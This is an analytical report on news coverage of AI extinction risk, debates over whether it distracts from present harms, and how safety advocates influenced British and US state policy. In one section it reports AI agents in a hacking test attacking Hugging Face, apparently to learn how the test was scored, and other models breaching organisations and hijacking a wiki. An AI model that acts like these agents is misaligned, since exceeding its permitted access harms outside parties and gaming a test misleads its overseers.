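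The letter mentioned propaganda and lost jobs alongside loss of control. A week later Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had been warning about AI for about two decades, wrote in Time magazine that if anyone built superhuman AI under present conditions, everyone on Earth would probably die. The next day a reporter asked the White House press secretary about this, and their exchange became another news story. Hilgartner and Bosk had described this kind of feedback between arenas.

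On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a small non-profit in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement that listed extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war among the dangers the world should give priority to reducing. The center left out policy to avoid arguments about what to do. The statement had more than 350 signatories at first, far fewer than the pause letter, but they included the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, none of whom had signed the earlier letter. It was news that executives thought their own industry might end humanity, and at 22 words the statement was short enough to print in full in any report.

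Dario Amodei of Anthropic signed the sentence but didn't support a pause. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) writes that slowing down made little sense in 2023 because researchers couldn't learn much about controlling stronger models from the weak ones they had. He compares studying those weak models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria.

### Who gets quoted

Before ChatGPT, most AI news was about products. *An Industry-Led Debate?* (J. Scott Brennen, Philip Howard and Rasmus Kleis Nielsen, 2018) examined 760 articles that six British outlets published in the first eight months of 2018. Nearly 60% were about companies' products, announcements or initiatives. A third of the sources came from industry, almost twice as many as from universities and six times as many as from government. About 12% of the articles mentioned Musk.

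In *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI*, Igor Ryazanov, Carl Öhman and Johanna Björklund analysed more than 49,000 sentences from 5,846 English-language articles published in the six months before and after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. After the release, attention to AI rose tenfold, coverage centred more on experts and political leaders, and writers linked AI more closely with danger. Their sample ends at about the time of the one-sentence statement. Jasper Roe and Mike Perkins, who studied British headlines from January to May 2023, also found that warnings of impending danger were a leading theme.

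These findings don't give the share of AI stories that mention extinction, because "danger" also covers plagiarism, fraud and unemployment. Even an accurate share could mislead, because the total amount of AI coverage also changes. If AI coverage grew tenfold and the share of stories mentioning extinction rose from 1% to 2%, there would be twenty times as many of those stories, but 98% of AI stories still wouldn't mention extinction.

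The categories of source also overlap. Geoffrey Hinton was both a university scientist and a Google employee until May 2023, when he left the company to speak freely about AI's dangers. Counting him as an expert rather than as an industry source makes the press look less dependent on industry. This is a bigger problem for AI than for most subjects because so many of its leading scientists work for companies.

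### The quieter years

Downs (1972), in *Up and down with ecology*, expected the public to lose interest in most problems before anyone had solved them. He described a cycle with five stages:

1. Experts are already alarmed, but the public isn't.
2. A dramatic series of events alarms the public, and people feel confident that society can fix the problem soon.
3. People gradually realise how much a solution would cost, including sacrifices by those who benefit from the way things are.
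4. Some people become discouraged, others feel threatened or bored, and a newer problem takes over.
5. The problem gets little attention apart from occasional revivals, though still more on average than before the cycle began.

*Issue-attention cycle* (2018), a blog post that reproduces much of Downs's article, finds support for the cycle in Gallup's polls on the most important problem, where economic conditions are a constant concern while most other issues come and go. Downs also thought that offices and programmes created at the peak of public attention usually survive after it fades. Guy Peters and Brian Hogwood's *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle* (1985) found that organisational activity peaks during or just after the period of greatest public concern. Britain's AI Safety Institute fits this pattern, since the government launched it in November 2023 and it outlasted that year's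 headlines.

The two years after the 2023 statements looked like Downs's fourth stage. In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed a letter asking for the right to warn the public about risks including extinction, but it didn't start another wave of coverage. At the international AI summit in Paris in February 2025, the American vice-president, JD Vance, said he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. Fewer Americans told pollsters in late 2024 than in 2023 that they worried about AI ending the human race.

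Downs's explanation for the decline fits less well than his stages do. He thought the cycle applied to problems that hurt a minority, result from arrangements that benefit a majority or a powerful few, and aren't exciting in themselves, or no longer are. AI does benefit powerful companies and many users, but extinction would kill everyone and hasn't hurt anyone yet. The public also never had to give anything up for a solution, because the companies didn't pause. A simpler explanation is that the six months passed, developers went on training larger models, and there was no visible event for television to cover.

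Amodei blamed the backlash partly on the people giving the warnings. In a January 2026 essay, he criticised "doomerism" and voices whose language reminded people of religion or science fiction. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who is more worried than Amodei, quotes the essay at length in *On The Adolescence of Technology* and calls this account of the backlash false. Strong language didn't prevent coverage. In September 2025 Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which became a New York Times bestseller. Amodei may still be right that such language puts off officials, since a book can sell well without persuading them.

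In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it could be done safely. More than 800 public figures were among the first to sign. They included Hinton and Bengio, who had signed earlier statements, and new signatories Steve Bannon, Prince Harry and the Duchess of Sussex. This unusual mix of names made the statement newsworthy even for readers with no interest in AI.

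### A break-in, a letter, a resignation and an essay

Hugging Face, which runs a website where developers share AI models, disclosed on 16 July 2026 that someone had attacked its systems. On 20 July OpenAI found that its own agents, AI programs that carry out long tasks by themselves, had probably attacked Hugging Face during a test of their hacking skills. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had taken part. They seemed to be trying mainly to find out how the test was scored.

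The incident hurt nobody and did very little economic damage, but it gave reporters a named victim, a famous company at fault and a short mystery, and they could cover it without taking a view on superintelligence. Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had breached three organisations during tests, but those incidents never became as prominent. *Not All Events Are Attended Equally* (Hoffman and Ocasio, 2001) describes a similar contrast in the trade journal *Chemical Week*, which gave substantial coverage to *Silent Spring*, the 1962 book on pesticides, but much less to *The Limits to Growth*, another major environmental book.

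AI company employees then made the warning harder to dismiss as coming from outsiders. *Pacing the Frontier*, their letter on slowing AI development, launched with more than 1,100 employee signatures. The employees' 2024 letter had 13 signatories, most of whom had already left their companies.

The next story came from one person. Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic on 8 September and wrote on X that the people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'* reports more than 125 million views. X can count one person several times, so fewer people than that may have seen it, but no newspaper has comparable reach. *The e-Rise and Fall of Social Problems* argued that blogs could change how people promote a problem, and Coxon was able to publish his warning without an editor. He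 then spoke to CNN, the Wall Street Journal and WIRED.

Coxon was newsworthy because he had worked on the core training of models at both OpenAI and Anthropic, and because colleagues publicly agreed with him. IBTimes Australia's *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits, Warning AI Builders Fear It Could Kill Us* reports that Evan Hubinger of Anthropic replied that Coxon was correct and gave his own estimate of more than 10%. LBC's *'They're gambling with our lives'* reports that Samuel Marks, another Anthropic researcher, also supported him in a personal capacity. As in 2018, people from industry dominated the story, but this time they were criticising the industry. IBTimes Australia observed that the line about killing us all was "the one that traveled", although Coxon told CNN that current models pose no risk of extinction.

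Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* four days later. He proposed placing outside evaluators in every frontier company, then coordination among companies in democratic countries, and finally coordination with other governments. He gave two reasons for changing his mind. AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer because it was helping to build its successors, and the Hugging Face attack had shown how a swarm of agents could behave. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet with a persistent botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

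A chief executive asking his own industry to slow down is unusual enough to be news, and his rivals' responses made it a bigger story. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis expressed support soon afterwards, while Donald Trump rejected a slowdown. The dispute gave reporters something new to cover after the essay was old. Amodei later published a second part, and Mowshowitz was analysing it on 2 December in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, so the argument had lasted nearly three months, at least among people who follow AI closely.

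### Did advocates or incidents cause the surge?

The dates support both explanations.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| 11–13 July | OpenAI's agents attack Hugging Face | Incident |
| 30 July | Anthropic discloses its models' three breaches | Incident |
| 26 August | METR reports on how the agents behaved | Investigation |
| 5–6 September | Reuters reports that OpenAI agents had hijacked a German wiki | Incident |
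| 8 September | Coxon resigns | Advocacy |
| 12 September | Amodei publishes his essay | Advocacy |

The incidents came first, so a September campaign can't have caused them. Amodei also says the attack helped change his mind, which is direct evidence that an incident led to advocacy. Climate change is a close precedent. Scientists' warnings about global warming got little public attention until the summer of 1988, when extreme heat and drought in the United States seemed to match what they had described.

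However, nearly two months passed between the attack and Coxon's resignation. Alberto says safety concerns "have gone mainstream" as of the resignation, even though the Hugging Face attack was already well known. An attack on a website also isn't, by itself, evidence that AI could cause extinction. Somebody has to argue that agents which ignore their limits today could be uncontrollable when they are more capable, as people like Coxon did. In the burst of 2023, advocates got extinction into the news without any accident, although the release of GPT-4 had just given them an impressive product to point to.

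Alberto mentions the possibility that Coxon's resignation was part of an orchestrated campaign, but considers it irrelevant and offers no evidence for it. The timing doesn't show whether there was one, because Hubinger and Marks might have replied quickly by prior agreement or because they saw a colleague's post and thought he was right. The employees' letter, which more than a thousand people signed, did take organisation, but that doesn't mean anyone planned everything that followed.

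The dates also can't show what would have happened if Coxon had stayed in his job. Reuters published its story about the German wiki two or three days before he resigned, so some of the attention might have come anyway. AI was improving quickly over the same weeks, and Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, which made anything its staff did more newsworthy. A daily count of stories that separated reports of break-ins from reports of extinction warnings could show whether extinction stories were already rising in late August, which would suggest the incidents mattered more, or jumped only on 8 September, which would suggest Coxon did.

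The most plausible explanation is that the incidents made an old warning believable and insiders connected it to extinction. This fits Hilgartner and Bosk's model, in which people promoting an issue need fresh drama but still have to define the problem. It would also explain why Anthropic's own breaches in July didn't have the same effect, since no one had yet used them to make a case that the public noticed.

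### Is the warning an advertisement?

Some critics think AI companies talk about extinction because it makes their products sound powerful. The charge dates to at least February 2019, when OpenAI held back the full version of its language model GPT-2 for fear of misuse and got headlines about an AI too dangerous to release. A company that says its technology could soon take over the internet is also telling investors how capable it will be. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was preparing its first public sale of shares and boasting of a $30 trillion market when Amodei published his essay. Alberto lists "a marketing ploy ahead of the IPO" among the ways people read the essay, but takes Amodei's worries at face value.

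Coxon answered that he had nothing to gain. Anthropic's staff must stay six months before they own any of their shares, and he left after four. That defends Coxon well, but not the company. He also argued more generally that executives tone down their fears for the press and express them privately, whereas people who were advertising would presumably do the opposite. Outsiders can't check private conversations, but Hubinger, who still works at Anthropic, admitted publicly that the company has no plan yet for aligning superintelligence, and a company would be unlikely to advertise that to customers. The warning also predates the companies, since Yudkowsky was making it more than a decade before OpenAI existed.

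Fear could still be good for business. Amodei can believe what he writes and also benefit from it, so the sacrifices a company makes are better evidence of its motives than its tone is. Anthropic committed to giving outside evaluators access similar to that of employees, which risks embarrassing disclosures but is a much smaller sacrifice than stopping a training run. Limits on the whole industry would also restrain Anthropic's competitors, at a time when Karpf thinks Anthropic is winning.

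Karpf agrees that commercial competition makes the dangers worse and that regulation should change the companies' incentives. His main objection, which would hold even if Amodei's concern were entirely genuine, is that the head of the leading company shouldn't decide the rules.

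## Does attention to extinction risk draw attention away from present harms?

When extinction risk became news in 2023, critics objected almost at once that it drew attention away from present harms. That June, the journal Nature ran an editorial headed "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". The philosopher Huw Price (2024), in *Big bang, low bar*, reports that the editors dismissed existential risk stories as fearmongering and compared them to a magician's sleight of hand. They also argued that the image of an all-powerful machine suits technology firms, because it attracts investment and weakens the case for regulation. The objection is older than ChatGPT. In *Expert views about missing AI narratives*, an interview study from 2022, one participant said that stories about superintelligence are easy to talk about, but that this doesn't make superintelligence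 the greatest risk.

The only direct experiments found no consistent sign that reading about extinction makes people worry less about present harms. But critics are at least as concerned that extinction risk draws the attention of editors, officials and funders away from those harms, and there is much less evidence about that.

### How the distraction is supposed to work

News space is limited, so a story about human extinction can push out one about a biased hiring program. It may also make the remaining stories look minor. BMJ's *Beyond the robot apocalypse* (2024) argues that misinformation, lost creative work and threats to privacy seem trivial compared with extinction.

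Officials' time is limited too. A minister who spends a month preparing a summit on loss of control has one month less to work on discrimination law. In Scientific American, Alex Hanna and Emily Bender accused AI companies of producing research reports that misdirect regulators towards imaginary scenarios. Officials can resist such misdirection, though. According to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, Britain's House of Lords said that apocalyptic fears were exaggerated and must not distract policymakers from more immediate issues.

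If the richest donors care most about extinction, their grants will also draw researchers towards it. *Whose Safety?* (Silva and Oduro, 2026) describes a similar effect inside companies. Developers publish frameworks listing the dangers that would make them hold back a model. Most cover weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control but not racial discrimination, though Nvidia's and Cohere's are exceptions. The frameworks influence which tests researchers build, and the tests influence which research gets funded and published.

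In a 2024 paper, Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres attributed such priorities to seven overlapping movements, which they grouped under the acronym TESCREAL. Gebru had earlier lost her job at Google after a dispute over a paper on the dangers of language models. The movements include transhumanism, effective altruism and longtermism, which gives great weight to future generations. Gebru and Torres trace the movements' ideas to eugenics. *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a page from Gebru's research institute, DAIR, presents the paper as an answer to why general AI became a dominant goal. As Silva and Oduro summarise the argument, the movements promise utopia and threaten apocalypse, and the threat has spurred believers to try to build general AI first. If so, their warnings probably won't slow the race.

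Brennan, in *The "TESCREAL" Bungle*, questions whether the label is informative, since it covers a loosely connected group of beliefs. Even if the theory's history is right, a forecast with disreputable origins can still be true. The theory is more useful for explaining who funds research on extinction risk than for judging whether that research is worth funding.

*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) breaks the distraction argument into premises and questions its causal steps. For example, talk of extinction may not have caused the investment boom. ChatGPT could have attracted the investment, and the speed of development could then have made people worry. The paper accepts that executives who resist regulation and offer to regulate themselves could distract from present harms, but questions whether talk of extinction made those executives prominent.

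### What happened when people read the headlines

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran three online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain between February and June 2024. They registered their hypotheses in advance, which makes it harder to select convenient results afterwards. One group read five headlines with opening lines about AI's catastrophic risks, a second read five about its immediate harms, and a third read five about its benefits. A control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times to keep the tone the same across groups.

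Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, or how big the impact would be. As intended, the extinction headlines raised AI's perceived capability to cause existential catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. The table shows the same headlines' effect on ratings of immediate harms. The last column gives the probability of a change at least that large if the headlines had no effect, adjusted for the number of hypotheses tested.

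| Rating of immediate harms | Experiment | Scale | Change | Adjusted *p* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | First | 1–5 | +0.18 | Under 0.01 |
| Capability | Third | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Capability | Third | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood | Second | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood | Third | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact | Second | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact | Third | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

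Only the perceived seriousness of present harms fell, as BMJ's argument predicts. The fall narrowly missed statistical significance at the usual 0.05 threshold and didn't recur in the larger third experiment. That experiment's unadjusted *p* of 0.45 implies that the true change could plausibly be anything from a fall of about 0.2 points to a rise of about 0.4. A small contrast effect is therefore still possible, but a large one is unlikely.

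The impact ratings are also strange, because participants rated existential catastrophe about the same as immediate harms and AI's benefits. Someone who rates human extinction no higher than biased software probably isn't using the scale to measure the size of an impact, so I would put less weight on these two rows than on the other five, which all show small rises.

*Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a blog post, says that the distraction claim "simply is not true". Hoes had no obvious wish to defend the warnings, which she had called "sci-fi doom" when announcing her paper. She made a more careful claim in a University of Zurich press release, saying that discussion of long-term risks doesn't automatically come at the expense of alertness to present ones. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) likewise treats the result as evidence about individuals,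 and leaves open whether the warnings draw funding or regulators' attention away from present harms.

The more cautious interpretation fits the experiments' design better. Participants could rate every risk as highly as they liked, whereas editors have limited space. The control group read nothing, but in a newspaper the extinction story takes the place of another story, which readers then don't see. Reading five headlines in one sitting also can't reproduce the effect of months of coverage, and the experiments didn't involve any editors, civil servants or grant committees.

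Extinction warnings were in the news for weeks in September 2026, which makes that month a closer test of sustained coverage. Polls that month still showed wide opposition to local data centres and no fall in the share of Americans who thought AI was harming society. The warnings may have displaced some stories, but there was no visible drop in other complaints about AI.

### How far apart are AI safety and AI ethics?

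AI ethics, the study of harms such as discrimination, surveillance and labour abuse, has its own researchers and conferences. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, measured how often these researchers work with AI safety researchers. From 102,329 papers at twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025, they selected 6,442 on safety or ethics. Of these, 609 (9.5%) matched keywords from both fields. Among authors with at least two papers, 83.1% of co-author ties linked people in the same field.

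If the same people had paired up at random, about half of all ties would have stayed within a camp, compared with the 83.1% observed, so the separation is real. Roytburg and Miller also give the share for each camp, 73.5% for safety and 68.2% for ethics. Together the figures imply about 2.8 ties within safety and 2.1 within ethics for every tie across the divide. But their calculation has only two camps, while just over half of the authors had a mixed record. Roytburg and Miller presumably assigned each of them to the side they leaned towards, which makes the divide look sharper than it is.

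Roytburg and Miller also found that the best-connected 5% of authors lie on 88.1% of the shortest paths between the safety and ethics fields. The abstract describes this as 5% of papers accounting for more than 85% of the connections, but the results section counts authors. The figure was still 86.4% when Roytburg and Miller shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random, so it mostly reflects a few people writing with a great many others.

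In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) used a language model to classify how 3,536 papers on AI safety or AI ethics treat the other field. The model classed 95.4% as not engaging with the other field, 59 papers as bridging the two and 32 as confrontational. In print, at least, researchers ignore the other field far more often than they attack it. Ignoring another field is normal in research, since a paper on biased medical images has no particular reason to discuss deceptive AI.

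Silva and Oduro examined 69,290 papers from ten conferences for signs that safety research was crowding out ethics research. The share of papers on safety rose from 0.5% in 2020 to 6.4% in 2025. The share on ethics stayed between 5% and 7%, while the number of ethics papers nearly quadrupled, from 318 to 1,213. At general machine learning and language conferences, however, the ethics share fell to 4.2%. This fall could reflect mild crowding out, or ethics research may have grown more slowly than the conferences did for other reasons.

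Very little of the new safety research is about catastrophe itself. Of 2,182 safety papers, Silva and Oduro put only 28 in the categories of control, scheming and deception, dangerous capabilities, and biological risk. Interpretability, attacks on models and alignment training made up 72%. Extinction risk probably motivated some of the researchers, but their results can also be useful to someone who has never thought about it.

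Evidence about funding is mostly anecdotal. One academic interviewed for *Studying People to Study AI* (Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues, 2026) said that "the safety groups have money and presence", but was one of only 17 interviewees and was describing the community around a single conference. Another interviewee, who reviews grant applications, saw promising movement towards funding research on AI's social effects. The accompanying survey of 93 experts found that technical researchers collaborated least across disciplines.

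Even complete funding records wouldn't show whether extinction research takes money from work on present harms, unless we also had some idea of what donors would have funded instead. A donor who fears extinction might otherwise have paid for pandemic research, not fairness audits, in which case AI ethics lost nothing. But when a university has only one post to fill, appointing a safety researcher means turning down someone else.

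### Do present harms crowd out extinction?

People who worry about extinction complain that present harms draw attention away from it. Silva and Oduro quote Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, who, when asked about present dangers, said that other issues will cease to matter once we are all extinct. Price argues more carefully that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it, a principle he calls "big bang, low bar". He concludes that people who dismiss extinction carry a heavier burden of proof than people who warn of it.

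Price's example is the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded in 1986, killing its crew of seven. NASA's managers had aimed for one catastrophic failure in 100,000 launches, while its engineers put the risk at about one in 100. For AI, Price suggests that even the accident rate of commercial flights, roughly one in 10 million, is a crude upper limit on acceptable risk. He argues that the probabilities claimed for AI are far from tiny, in response to the familiar objection that avoiding even tiny risks would rule out almost anything. His principle is convincing as a guide to when to take a risk seriously, but it is much less useful for deciding how to divide a budget. Price wants the same community to handle both kinds of risk.

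Campaigners may also drop extinction from their own messages. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) argues that warnings of extinction have not produced sustained mobilisation, and that concern rises when campaigns talk about jobs, relationships and mental health. The researchers tested messages on 1,063 people. A campaign that took this advice might recruit more supporters, but many would join to protect their jobs and might leave once they got a retraining scheme. The paper predates the warnings of September 2026, which got far more attention than earlier ones.

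### Remedies that serve both

Some people reject the choice between addressing present harms and preventing extinction. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argues that today's harms can make other existential risks worse. For instance, a public that can't tell real footage from fake would be harder to protect in a pandemic. Brauner and Chan (2023), in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*, argue that addressing current problems could help prevent extinction. Noema's *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, which is sceptical of extinction risk from AI, reaches a similar conclusion.

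Audits are the best example of a shared remedy. An outside auditor with access to a model could check whether it makes biased loan decisions and whether it helps users build weapons. The tests differ, but both could rely on the same legal right of access, the same secure computers and some of the same staff. Roytburg and Miller suggest using interpretability, developed largely in safety research, for the audits that ethics researchers want. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found that researchers in both fields worry about poor transparency and weak governance.

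Liability is more useful against present harms than against extinction. A company that has to pay for the damage its models do has a reason to test them more carefully, but nobody could sue after extinction. Liability can reduce that risk only indirectly, by punishing companies for smaller accidents that might come first.

The remedies sometimes conflict. Silva and Oduro cite research showing that filters for toxic language harm people who write in African American English. Publishing a model's weights lets independent researchers look for bias, but nobody can recall the weights if the model turns out to be dangerous.

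### Facts and values

Much of the dispute is factual, even where the data are poor. Researchers could find out whether extinction stories replace stories about other AI harms or about something unrelated, and they could ask safety donors what else they would have funded. The probability of extinction is also factual, and it affects the argument more than the debate over longtermism suggests. A 1% chance would mean enough expected deaths among people alive today to make extinction a high priority even for someone who gives no weight to future generations, but a chance of one in 10 million would not.

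But agreeing on the probability wouldn't end the dispute. Someone could accept a 1% chance of extinction and still think that a government's first duty is to Black patients whom a hospital's algorithm too rarely refers for care, because that wrong is happening now and somebody is responsible for it. Geoffrey Hinton has called machines that surpass us a more serious threat to humanity than bias and discrimination. Silva and Oduro object that whoever defines catastrophe also decides whose suffering counts as one.

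## How do small groups get existential risk onto the policy agenda?

Small networks of researchers, donors and campaigners have influenced policy on catastrophic AI risk most where few others were paying attention. They helped shape Britain's AI institute in 2023 and the frontier-model laws that California and New York adopted in 2025. By early December 2026 they hadn't won a binding federal law in the United States, although far more voters and politicians were talking about the danger.

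### Experts whom officials rely on

When a problem is technical and its consequences are uncertain, politicians depend on specialists to interpret it. Haas (1992) called networks of such specialists "epistemic communities" in *Introduction*, the opening article of a special issue of *International Organization*. Members have recognised expertise in a subject and share values, beliefs about causes, standards of evidence and a policy goal. According to the article's abstract, they explain cause and effect to governments, frame the debate and propose specific policies. In the same issue, Haas also described how atmospheric scientists and sympathetic officials moved the American government and the chemical company DuPont towards controls on the gases that were destroying the ozone layer.

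The AI safety community fits this definition only partly. Its members broadly share values and a goal, but critics dispute whether they are the recognised experts on extinction. Atmospheric scientists could measure ozone, whereas nobody can measure the chance that AI will end humanity. Cross (2013) observes in *Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later* that most later research looked narrowly at groups of scientists, usually in single case studies. That research is therefore a limited guide to a network that includes donors, forecasters and company employees. Case studies of influential experts also can't show how often experts fail to gain influence.

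### Why a proposal has to be ready in advance

In *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies*, first published in 1984, the political scientist John Kingdon explained why governments act on a problem at one moment and not another. He drew on 247 interviews with people in and around the federal government, and described three "streams" that usually flow separately. The problem stream consists of conditions that officials have come to see as needing action, often after an accident. The policy stream consists of proposals that specialists develop and discard. The politics stream includes elections, interest groups and the public mood. DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis explain that the streams can join during a brief "policy window".

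Attention often moves on before anyone can design a solution from scratch, so a proposal has to exist before the window for policy change opens. Cairney and Zahariadis (2016) add that most windows close before anyone can use them. According to Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026), a crisis can open a window, and so can "policy entrepreneurs", people who promote a proposal and look for a chance to attach it to a problem. Although a small group can't cause an accident or win a national election, it can do this work cheaply, for example by keeping a draft bill ready for years.

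New technology can also draw officials' attention to a problem without an accident. In May 2026, the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #73* linked the growing visibility of AI safety and cybersecurity in Washington to the release of two models, Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5.

Kingdon's model is easier to apply after a law passes than before, because by then a historian can nearly always find a problem, a proposal and a favourable political moment. A better test is to look at what the law contains and who had written those provisions beforehand.

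### How the AI safety community organised itself

*Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (Ahmed and colleagues, 2024), an ethnography of the field, opens with an imagined computer science student. She joins a campus group that reads *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom's book on the dangers of machines smarter than people, and then finds online forums on the same subject. She takes a job building language models and reads safety papers from the forums in her spare time. Eventually she realises that the community that shaped her choices also influences companies, universities and governments.

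Ahmed and colleagues studied four places where the community forms and spreads its ideas: forums and career advice, AI forecasting, safety research, and prize competitions. Career advisers, for example, send people into technology companies and policy organisations, where they can pass on what they learned. The cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried sped this up in 2022 by funding research, media and other projects through his FTX Future Fund. FTX collapsed that November and the fund dissolved, but the community survived, and within a year policymakers on both sides of the Atlantic were asking it for solutions.

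People who read the same forums and depend on the same few donors risk mistaking agreement for evidence. Navaie (2026) takes up this warning in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* and proposes independent checks as a remedy. In a pilot study of ten alignment papers, none cited an independent replication, outside audit or external test of its main claim. Only one person coded the papers, and the sample is so small that the true share citing such a check could be as high as 28%. Nine of the ten seriously discussed their limitations, so the problem seems to be a lack of outside checking rather than a lack of candour.

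Others reply that the field is less uniform than it looks. *Big Picture AI Safety* (McLean, 2024) reports on 17 interviews with safety experts, who disagreed with one another and with the standard views more than the interviewers had expected. Open Philanthropy, the field's largest donor, also ran an essay contest in 2023 and gave the top prizes to two essays that challenged common arguments for imminent or uncontrollable AI. Bo and colleagues describe how the field has responded to criticism by incorporating work on governance and the safety of whole systems.

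These replies address part of the charge. Seventeen insiders can disagree about how AI might go wrong and still all assume that the question deserves a career. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* suggests that by building its own intellectual community outside the universities, the field left behind academia's problems and perhaps some of its strengths. Officials may mistake advice from a think tank, a forecaster and a company researcher for three separate opinions when it all comes from one source.

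### Advisers on someone else's payroll

In October 2023 Politico reported that the Horizon Institute for Public Service was paying the salaries of AI advisers in congressional offices and federal agencies. Its main funder was Open Philanthropy, which the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna finance. Critics told Politico that the network was steering Congress to focus on distant catastrophes and to favor licensing rules that could protect leading AI companies from competitors.

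Horizon answered that it doesn't pursue a policy agenda or screen applicants for belief in long-term AI risk, and that its fellows hold varied views. Host offices interview the fellows and direct their work. Outside groups had also been paying for congressional fellows in science and technology for decades before Horizon did.

Politico documented who paid the fellows and where they worked. Showing that a fellow changed a bill is much harder, because a senator who asks for an AI adviser may already be worried about AI. Fellows could also influence policy through routine work, such as deciding which experts to invite to a briefing. Disclosing each fellow's funder is a reasonable safeguard, but it wouldn't reveal that kind of influence.

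### Bletchley and the British institute

The British government moved fastest. In April 2023 Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, published an essay in the Financial Times calling for a slower race to "God-like AI". In May the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, a few days before they signed the one-sentence statement on extinction. By the end of June Sunak had announced a global summit and put Hogarth in charge of a new £100 million AI taskforce.

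On 1 and 2 November, 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union met at Bletchley Park and signed a declaration that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". The declaration was not binding, but Britain turned the taskforce into the AI Safety Institute, which had staff, a budget and early access to some companies' models.

This is probably the clearest case of a few people changing what a government did. No election or street protest forced Sunak to act, and his government could find the money without new legislation. He had his own reasons, since leading on AI gave post-Brexit Britain a role in a field that American and Chinese companies dominated. ChatGPT had also made governments want AI policies. Without the safety advocates, Britain would probably still have acted on AI in 2023, but it might well have set up a fund for start-ups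 instead.

The institute lasted because it could adapt. The Labour government that took office in 2024 kept it. In February 2025 the government renamed it the AI Security Institute and put more emphasis on crime and national security. That October, Transformer's *The AI midterms have already begun* reported that its new interim director was Adam Beaumont, formerly head of AI at GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency.

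### One vetoed bill and two laws

California's Senate Bill 1047 began with advocates. State senator Scott Wiener of San Francisco introduced it in February 2024. One of its official sponsors was the political arm of the Center for AI Safety, which had published the extinction statement. The bill covered models that cost over $100 million and took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train. Their developers would have had to write a safety plan, be able to shut the model down, and hire outside auditors. The state could have sued them over mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage.

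Both houses passed the bill. OpenAI, Meta, Google and prominent Californian Democrats opposed it, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September. He argued that the bill regulated models by size, whether or not anyone used them in risky settings, and that a small model could be just as dangerous. He then asked a group of academics for advice.

Wiener used their advice to write Senate Bill 53, which Newsom signed on 29 September 2025, a year after the veto. It requires large frontier developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risk and to report serious safety incidents to the state, and it protects employees who raise concerns. It drops the vetoed bill's liability provisions, compulsory audits and shutdown requirement. It defines a catastrophe as an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion in damage, so it also covers incidents far short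 of extinction.

New York followed a similar course. Assembly member Alex Bores co-wrote the RAISE Act. According to The New Republic's *Dems Want to Regulate AI. But Will AI Money Divide Them?*, the act makes frontier companies publish information about their safety protocols and disclose safety breaches. The legislature passed it in June 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after negotiating changes that brought it closer to California's law and lowered the fines.

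This pattern fits Kingdon's account of policy windows. Advocates failed at the first window, but when the next one opened they had a tested draft, a committed sponsor and a list of objections to answer. To succeed, they gave up most of what had made the first bill strict. The 10²⁶ threshold came from President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, and it also appears in a Utah bill and in the main bill before Congress. A few specialists chose the number as a rough marker of danger, and it has become a standard way to decide whom these rules cover.

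In Utah, a letter from the White House was enough to stop such a bill. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that Doug Fiefia, a Republican who had worked at Google, proposed public safety plans, incident reports and a right for whistleblowers to sue. His bill cleared a House committee without dissent. On 12 February 2026 the White House wrote to the state Senate's majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill, which then died in the Senate. Fiefia still won his June primary against a sitting senator, by 69.5% to 30.5%, and plans to bring the bill back.

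### What did the election money buy?

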